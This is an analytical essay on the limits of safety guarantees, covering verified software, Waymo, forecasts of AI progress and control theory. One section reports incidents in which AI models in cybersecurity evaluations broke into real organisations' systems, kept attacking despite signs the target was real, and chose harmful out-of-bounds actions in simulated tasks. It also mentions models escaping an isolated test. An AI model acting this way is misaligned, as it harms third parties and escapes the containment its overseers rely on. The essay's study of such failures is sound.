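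A sound overapproximation gives bounds that hold for every plan, so even an exhaustive search will not find a plan whose real outcome falls outside them. One held-out event outside the bounds is enough to show that a learned model lacks this property, but no amount of matching data can prove that a model has it, because the planner may choose a plan unlike any in the records.

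## What happened to verified software and deployed AI in the field

A proof about a program covers every input the program could receive, including inputs no one has recorded. Engineers have had machine-checked proofs about compilers and operating systems since the late 2000s, and attackers and testers have since tried hard to break this software. They have rarely found mistakes in the verified code itself, but they have found many where it connects to unverified code, hardware or a network.

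### Attacks on a verified helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS to find out whether formal proofs could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. At the start, a Red Team of professional attackers had six weeks with the programme's vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take control of the quadcopter in flight.

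The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved several properties of the new version. For example, it discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and any valid message that reaches it eventually affects the motors. The proof does not cover radio jamming, which can still stop messages from arriving. The Red Team spent six weeks on this version and could not break in.

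For the next, harder test, the researchers added an unverified Linux system to run a camera and used seL4 to separate it from the flight software. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers had proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of code match their specification and keep programs apart. This time the Red Team received full administrator rights on the Linux side. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not disturb the flight or get out of their partition.

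Six weeks without a break-in would be weak evidence by itself, but the Red Team had broken into the original vehicles in the same amount of time, and the proof explains the difference.

The researchers also did not have to predict what the attackers would do, because the proof covers any program that someone might run on the Linux side. It would therefore cover an AI system more capable than its makers too. But the proof covers only what one program can do to another inside a computer, which is far simpler than a power grid. Even so, the kernel took two person-years to write and 11 to prove correct, plus nine for improving the proof tools. Fisher and colleagues advise verifying only the parts on which the security of the whole system depends.

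In the last phase, the researchers added verified software that keeps the helicopter inside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived with malware could make it leave that area. This guarantee is closer to a claim about outcomes, so it also depends on things outside the software, such as correct position readings. The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked.

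### Random tests of compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

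One of the 11 was CompCert, whose makers had proved that its output behaves as the source code requires. In one test, a program asked whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is always 0 or 1, and the compiled version answered no. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, an unverified part that prepares the source code for the verified part. Two more came from CompCert's model of one type of processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. (The next program in the chain rejected the faulty instructions, so they did no harm.)

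CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. They never found in CompCert the kind of optimisation bug they had found in every other compiler they tested. These results are strong evidence that the proof prevented the errors it covered. They do not establish how often CompCert fails in practice, because random programs are not a sample of the programs people write. Csmith also left out some common features of C, such as text strings and numbers with a decimal point.

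*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists later bugs, again in parts the proof did not cover. An error in an unverified routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four types of processor, with no warning.

Another error had not yet caused any harm. CompCert's description of several processors omitted the fact that certain instructions overwrite certain registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. This was harmless only because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. If someone had added a common optimisation that used them, CompCert would have produced wrong code "though all proofs would go through". An error like this can go unnoticed in a world model for years, until a new planner starts to use the part that is wrong.

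### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Many online services keep copies of their data on several computers so that they can continue when one fails. The programs that coordinate the copies are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three that came with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

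| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination protocol | 0 | None found, though the search took more than eight months |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported any program as verified if the proof software crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | Code relied on every message arriving exactly once, over a network that can lose or repeat messages |

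The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The parts with bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, but nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. One of the 11 arose in code generated from the verified program itself. That code ran out of memory when a computer rejoined the others after missing more than 500,000 requests. The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use.

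The specification bug in the table was in IronFleet, which protected against repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included that property. seL4 has a similar gap. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the kernel provably matches its formal specification, but that nobody has yet proved that this specification guarantees all the behavior the reference manual describes.

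For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. They also studied only three verified systems, all research prototypes, and could not tell how many bugs they had missed. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is a success for verification.

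In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a verified program's assumptions about the network and the disk are a small world model. Experts wrote these models, and people designed the equipment they describe, yet the models contained many errors. Models of customers or attackers will probably contain more.

However, the assumptions were easy to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that runs simple checks, such as repeating and reordering messages and interrupting disk writes, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A grid operator could test the code that reads the frequency meters in the same way, but could not cut transmission lines at random to test the model of the grid.

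### Known gaps: processors and a Mars landing

When a program reaches a choice that depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor saves time by guessing the outcome and carrying on. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it has loaded into the cache, a small, fast memory, stay there. Another program can detect this by timing its own operations. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrated that attackers can use such traces to read a program's confidential data. The weakness affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM in billions of devices.

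The existing proofs relied on models of the processor that described the result of each instruction but not how long it takes or what it leaves in the cache. Spectre exploited these omissions without revealing a faulty step in the proofs. *What the Proofs Assume* says seL4's proof that secrets cannot leak between programs depends on the hardware model including every channel through which information can flow, and acknowledges, "We know this not to be the case." seL4's proofs that the kernel follows its specification, and that one program cannot alter another's data without permission, do not depend on this assumption.

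The gap was also known before Spectre. Sison cites attacks on caches published in 2006 and on branch prediction published in 2007. So even when a list of assumptions is honest and complete, people can underestimate how much one item matters.

Repairing the models has taken years. Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021) compare defences against Spectre in *SoK* and note that developers of verification tools must now reason about processor details they used to ignore. Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026) include the processor's guesses in the model in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*. They compare what a program leaks with and without guessing, and call it secure if guessing reveals nothing extra.

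Protecting seL4 requires hardware support as well as better models. According to Sison, the kernel would have to clear every small cache when it switches between programs, then wait until a fixed moment so that the time taken reveals nothing. On the mainstream processors that researchers examined, software cannot clear some of the traces that programs leave behind. A research processor now has the necessary instructions, and the seL4 team is working on a proof for hardware of that kind. Engineers can therefore change the hardware to fit a model they can verify, an option that weather modelers don't have.

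The software check on the Perseverance lander left out even more, including the descent itself. The landing succeeded, but that is weak evidence that the check helped. If half of Mars missions fail and software accounts for a fifth of the risk, even perfect software raises the chance of success only from about 50 to about 60 percent, so the landing was almost as likely to succeed without the check.

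### An AI test with an open connection

AI companies also rely on assumptions about computer systems when they test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has its Claude models try to break into practice networks without some of the safeguards used in the released versions. This is safe only if the practice network is sealed off. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

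The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about it, so the testers and the models started with the same false assumption. Because Anthropic had relied on that assumption when it left the safeguards off, this one mistake meant that the tests had neither isolation nor safeguards.

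In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. It revised that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after finding a fourth incident and rerunning parts of the first three with altered evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. Clearer signs hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased model stopped without prompting once it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

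The false assumption explains how the models reached real systems, but only partly why they did harm there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case that suggests this. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the institute had deliberately given it access.

Two predictions failed in the Anthropic incidents. The first was that the network was closed, which someone could have checked beforehand by trying every route out of it. The second was that the models would behave acceptably if they did reach a real system, which is much harder to check. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its permitted limits. The company learned of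 this distribution shift from the incidents.

### Waymo's average and a closed freeway

Waymo's driverless cars have a very good average record and some conspicuous failures, and *Fortune* reported on both in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

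In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

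The average supports a prediction about the next ten million miles, as long as the roads and the software stay much the same. That prediction is probably the most useful thing for a city to know when deciding whether to admit the cars. But the average is almost no help in predicting whether a car will recognise a closed road. It covers only injury crashes, so the 82 percent would be the same if cars drove into closures every week without hurting anyone. A single case is enough to refute a claim that the cars never enter a closed road, however good the average is.

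It also matters that several cars made the same mistake. Independent errors average out over a large fleet, as differences between households do on a power grid. But cars running the same software can all misread the same scene, so one unusual road layout can cause many errors in one day.

A second program that checks each planned manoeuvre may not catch such errors because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it tests the plan against the car's own model of its surroundings. If that model shows a closed lane as open, the checker will approve the plan.

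### Failures without a denominator

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Case reports rarely give the second number, and when they do, it can be misleading. By July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real system, or about one in 23,500. But few of those runs may have combined an open connection with a task that the model could not complete inside the practice network.

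Anthropic later built a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these figures may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Converting the 80 percent figure into a failure rate for deployed systems would also require knowing how often similar conditions arise, which cannot be determined from the incidents.

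Failures also go unrecorded unless someone notices them. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had detected the intrusions. The fourth incident, in January 2026, remained unknown until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

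Few companies search on that scale, so published cases over-represent failures that are easy to see, such as a car on a closed freeway. They are much less likely to include a model that gives slightly worse advice to thousands of people. Published cases can also make a technology look worse than it is, because nobody reports a car that stops correctly at a row of cones.

Counting every mile, as Waymo does, avoids part of this problem, but only for events that someone has decided to record. The rates of rare events also remain uncertain. If some kind of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, it could still happen as often as about once every 90 million miles, by the rule of three.

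## Forecasts of AI's effects compared with what happened

Waymo's mileage shows how its cars have performed so far, but a verifier has to judge an AI system's effects before they happen. Some published forecasts of AI models' training loss, test scores, and effects on things like work and health can now be compared with what happened. Developers can predict loss very accurately. Test scores have surprised most forecasters, and even experts have sometimes been wrong about the direction of an effect.

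### From training loss to test scores

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. Its loss is a measure of error that falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually follow. As developers use more computation, C, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ + c.

Developers estimate a, b and c from smaller models, where c is the loss that would remain however much computation they used. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made this way. Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

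OpenAI also predicted how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve. The predictions were accurate for most difficulty levels, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Performance was harder to predict on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which a model judges whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

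Test scores are harder to predict than loss partly because a steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. If its accuracy per step rises to 99 percent, it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent accuracy it succeeds in 90 percent.

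Forecasters who agree that a trend is exponential can still disagree about its speed. METR, which measures AI abilities, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that this length doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the length would grow 11-fold at the 210-day rate and 42-fold at the 135-day rate.

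### A tournament from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

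| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3 percent sometimes happens, so the last row alone would not prove much. All four results together are hard to explain as bad luck. But the mistakes are not independent, because progress in the same kind of AI model contributed to all four.

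The forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the machines captured 0.01 million. Predicting faster progress in every technology would therefore have made the AI forecasts more accurate but the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts less accurate.

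Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. They do not work well as a world model, though, because an operator cannot use either to predict what a new action would change.

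More recent forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back at a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI produced a proof for one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

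Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on the wider economy's output or employment by now. That is good evidence against predicting a sudden transformation, but assuming no change would have led to the same forecast.

### Developers who expected to work faster

An employer who knows that AI will pass a programming test still does not know whether it will make programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

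The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but their working time rose by 19 percent. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, not the 91 they expected. After finishing, they still believed AI had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

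The trial was small, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent slowdown to a 39 percent slowdown. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and their developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may be more useful in other settings and that better models might speed up the same developers.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18 percent for the ten who had taken part before and by 4 percent for the newcomers. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without it. The experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that AI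 helped most, so the true saving was probably larger.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had an AI model and eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This pilot compares two AI models, so it does not show how either compares with working without AI.

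Speed may also be a poor measure of AI's benefit. With AI, a researcher might build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may not have been worth a week's work. METR (2026) therefore asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed that spring how much more value they created with AI.

A careful modeller could have allowed for this uncertainty with a bound, such as "AI will at most halve or double the time a task takes". The average effects in both of METR's trials comparing work with and without AI fall within that bound. But it is too loose for a manager to use in deciding whether to buy the tools.

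### Radiologists and call centres

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. In 2025, Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year and that radiologist vacancies were at an all-time high.

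Hinton was closer to the truth about what AI would be able to do. A Swedish trial, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists working without it, and did not raise more false alarms. The trial tested AI working with radiologists, so it does not show that AI could replace them.

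Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to the medical news site ecancer. Even a saving that large need not reduce employment. If radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans, the saving frees about 15 percent of their working day, and a 17 percent rise in the number of patients would fill the day again. A forecast of employment therefore has to include demand for scans, radiologists' other work, and the rules on who may sign a diagnosis. A forecast of job losses may also be a reflexive prediction, since people who believe it may choose another career and leave hospitals short of staff.

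Call-centre employment has fallen, as predicted, but more slowly. In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, told the *Financial Times* that AI could leave only a minimal need for call centres in as little as a year. In October 2026 Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak.

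That is a real change after more than ten years of growth. It began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though this does not prove that chatbots caused it. *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026 that the industry association in the Philippines had counted about 60,000 additional workers in 2025. A forecast of only the global total would have missed this difference between countries. Job losses alone also do not measure the harm to workers. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, half of those who moved on went to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

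### A year of revised timelines

Some of the most detailed forecasts of advanced AI come from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. They found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Some predictions were too high and others too low. The best score on one programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent, while OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

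Since then the group has moved its dates earlier several times. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little and felt "somewhat more confident". At that point Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and his co-authors expected it later. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put its likely arrival in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

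Their main reason was a METR study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 percent.

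They then used several methods to calculate new dates. Extending recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. They had not settled on why the model had been so wrong.

The evidence behind the revision is hard for outsiders to check because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fall to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

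Tadepalli (2026) thinks in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have revised their dates too quickly. More computing power for experiments may explain much of the speed-up, and faster AI research does not show that AI will soon master fields where data are slow to collect. The second objection seems stronger against the forecast that AI will beat experts at everything than against the forecast about AI research.

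Revising the August dates in response to strong evidence from METR was good practice, but the size of the revision shows how little anyone could rely on the earlier dates. The same forecasters, using a model they had just improved, moved their dates by a year or more within three months, and one report was the largest single reason. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. A safety plan that depended on knowing the year in advance would have had to change just as abruptly.

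### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. Researchers often score these forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025. It happened, so a forecast of 8.6 percent scores (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

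ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, averages such scores over many questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. The best AI model scored 0.101, about the same as giving the right answer a 68 percent probability every time. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy it could not distinguish from superforecasters'. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

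Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so ForecastBench has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. But Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a similar result from a contest in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same new questions. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant lead, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

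Entrants are also given the market's current price on market questions, which is a good forecast in itself. Dominus (2026) found that 442 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the market price.

These results show that AI makes good forecasts cheaper, but they are little evidence of whether it can forecast further ahead. Systems join ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission, so the newest ones have a record only on questions that resolve quickly. No one can check a 2026 system's five-year forecasts until 2031. Researchers could test it on past events instead, but its training data may include the outcomes. AI systems have so far shared human forecasters' bias about AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander,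 2026) reports that in early summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

Most contest questions are about what will happen, but a world model has to predict what would happen if someone took a given action. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" Even a good answer may not show whether A causes B. For example, high power reserves can predict trouble on a grid without causing it. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, which researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed, as they can't do with a national economy.

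The Brier score is also a weak test of forecasts about rare disasters. If the true chance of a blackout is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent is wrong by a factor of ten, but this error raises the score by an average of only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. That difference would be too small to detect in any contest held so far. An AI system could therefore match the Brier scores of the best human forecasters and still be far too confident that a dangerous plan is safe.

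### Which forecasts get checked

How accurate forecasters seem depends heavily on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. Todd looked mainly at forecasts of test scores and revenue, and concluded that nearly everyone had been too cautious. These findings can both be right, because loud predictions often come from company leaders, whom Todd also found too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

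Grading forecasts before all their target dates have passed also introduces a bias. By 2026, a prediction that something will happen by 2025 has proved right or wrong. A prediction that it will happen in 2054 can be graded by then only if the event has already happened, which means the predicted date was too late. The long-range forecasts graded so far will therefore look too cautious, even if most long-range forecasts eventually prove accurate. Questions with a fixed closing date, like those in the 2022 tournament, avoid this bias.

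Contests also favour questions with a clear answer, such as a test score, a price or a number of jobs. Even these are becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this is true of the abilities most relevant to automating AI research. Contests also can't score a forecast that nobody thought to request. Anthropic, for example, did not ask before release how its models would behave if a supposedly sealed test network turned out to be open.

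Past accuracy gives some reason to trust a forecaster on similar questions over similar periods. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about superintelligence, which has no close precedent. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and forecasts of the risk of human extinction by 2100 were all close to zero, so the results offer little help in choosing between experts who disagree about that risk. The tournament's next batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

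## Control without long-range prediction

A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is warm enough, and soon measures again. Engineers call this feedback. It works on mild days, on freezing days and when someone leaves a window open, as long as the heater is strong enough. Where feedback works, a safety guarantee can cover a much longer period than any forecast can.

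### How much a controller has to know

A room is easy to control because its temperature drifts slowly and then settles. It is harder to balance a broom on your hand, because a small tilt grows by itself. Control theorists describe such systems with the equation

Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ.

Here X is the distance from the target, Z is an outside disturbance and U is the controller's correction. If a is greater than 1, errors grow unless the controller corrects them. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that the controller needs to receive only one of ⌊a⌋ + 1 possible messages about X at each step, where ⌊a⌋ is the value of a rounded down to a whole number.

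If errors grow by half at each step, a is 1.5 and the two messages "too high" and "too low" are enough. Suppose disturbances never exceed 1 and the controller knows that X is between −20 and 20. After the message "too high", X must be between 0 and 20, and would grow to between 0 and 30. The controller subtracts 15, which leaves X within 15 of the target, or within 16 after the disturbance. Repeating the procedure lowers this limit to 13, then 10.75, and eventually almost to 4. X then stays within that limit indefinitely, although the controller never predicts more than one step ahead.

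Two messages are not quite enough for an error that doubles at each step. Each message halves the range, the doubling restores it, and the disturbances make it a little wider every time. This is an example of the data-rate theorem. If a system has several modes (patterns of deviation that each grow or shrink at their own rate), the controller must receive more than

Σ log₂|aᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the modes that grow. An error that doubles every second therefore takes more than one bit per second to control, and three such errors take more than three.

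A better forecast of the disturbances does not lower this minimum. With M possible messages per step, a controller can distinguish at most Mⁿ cases after n steps, while the uncertainty about the starting state has grown by a factor of aⁿ. If M is less than a, the uncertainty grows faster than the controller can reduce it. Kostina and colleagues prove that this holds even for a controller that knows every future disturbance.

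The theorem does not guarantee safety, because "stable" here means only that the average size of X (or of some power of X) stays bounded, and X may still cross a given limit. If very large disturbances are possible, the controller has to check now and then whether X is still in the expected range. If it is not, the controller in the 2018 paper stops correcting and searches ever wider ranges until it finds X again, and a power grid might black out during that search.

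The controller also needs an accurate value for a. If it uses 1.5 when the true value is 1.9, an X of 20 grows to 38, the controller subtracts 15, and X ends up at 23, further from the target than before. So feedback needs a model, but only of the next step. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that the required data rate depends on both how unstable the system is and how uncertain its parameters are.

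### Steering a chaotic system

Feedback can also control chaotic systems whose long-term behaviour nobody can predict. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle by making only small changes to one setting. A chaotic system typically has many cycles it could repeat forever, but the slightest disturbance throws it off them. The controller waits until the system passes close to one of these cycles, then keeps it there with small adjustments to the setting.

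A standard example is the formula x → rx(1 − x), a simple model of how an animal population x changes from year to year. With r at 3.9, the population fluctuates chaotically. It would stay at 0.7436 if it landed exactly there, but any small deviation grows 1.9-fold each year. If x is 0.001 too high, raising r by 0.01 for one year cancels almost all the error. A controller that can change r by only 0.01 has to wait until x comes within 0.001 of the target, which can take hundreds of years.

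Ott and colleagues' method can work from measurements of a system, without its equations, but noise can make it fail. Within months, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between cycles at will.

Control can require far less precision than prediction. Predicting the frictionless pinball game about 12 bounces ahead requires a camera accurate to the width of an atom. If errors grow fivefold with each bounce and the player can adjust the ball's course each time, the data-rate theorem implies that keeping the ball close to a chosen path takes only a little over 2.3 bits of information per bounce. This result holds only near the path. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that for nonlinear systems, holding the state near a point and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems.

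The controller also needs a way to act on every growing mode. Weather forecast errors grow slowly enough to measure, but nobody can act on the atmosphere in enough places to steer it.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, described a limit on the responses available to a controller. If a regulator responds identically to two different disturbances, it will generally get two different outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states this as

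V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of disturbances, responses and outcomes. We can measure each as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as when thick walls keep a room's temperature steadier. With 16 disturbances, 4 responses and no buffering, at least 4 different outcomes remain. Safety often doesn't require a constant outcome. An emergency stop, for example, is a single response, and it is enough if stopping is acceptable whatever has gone wrong.

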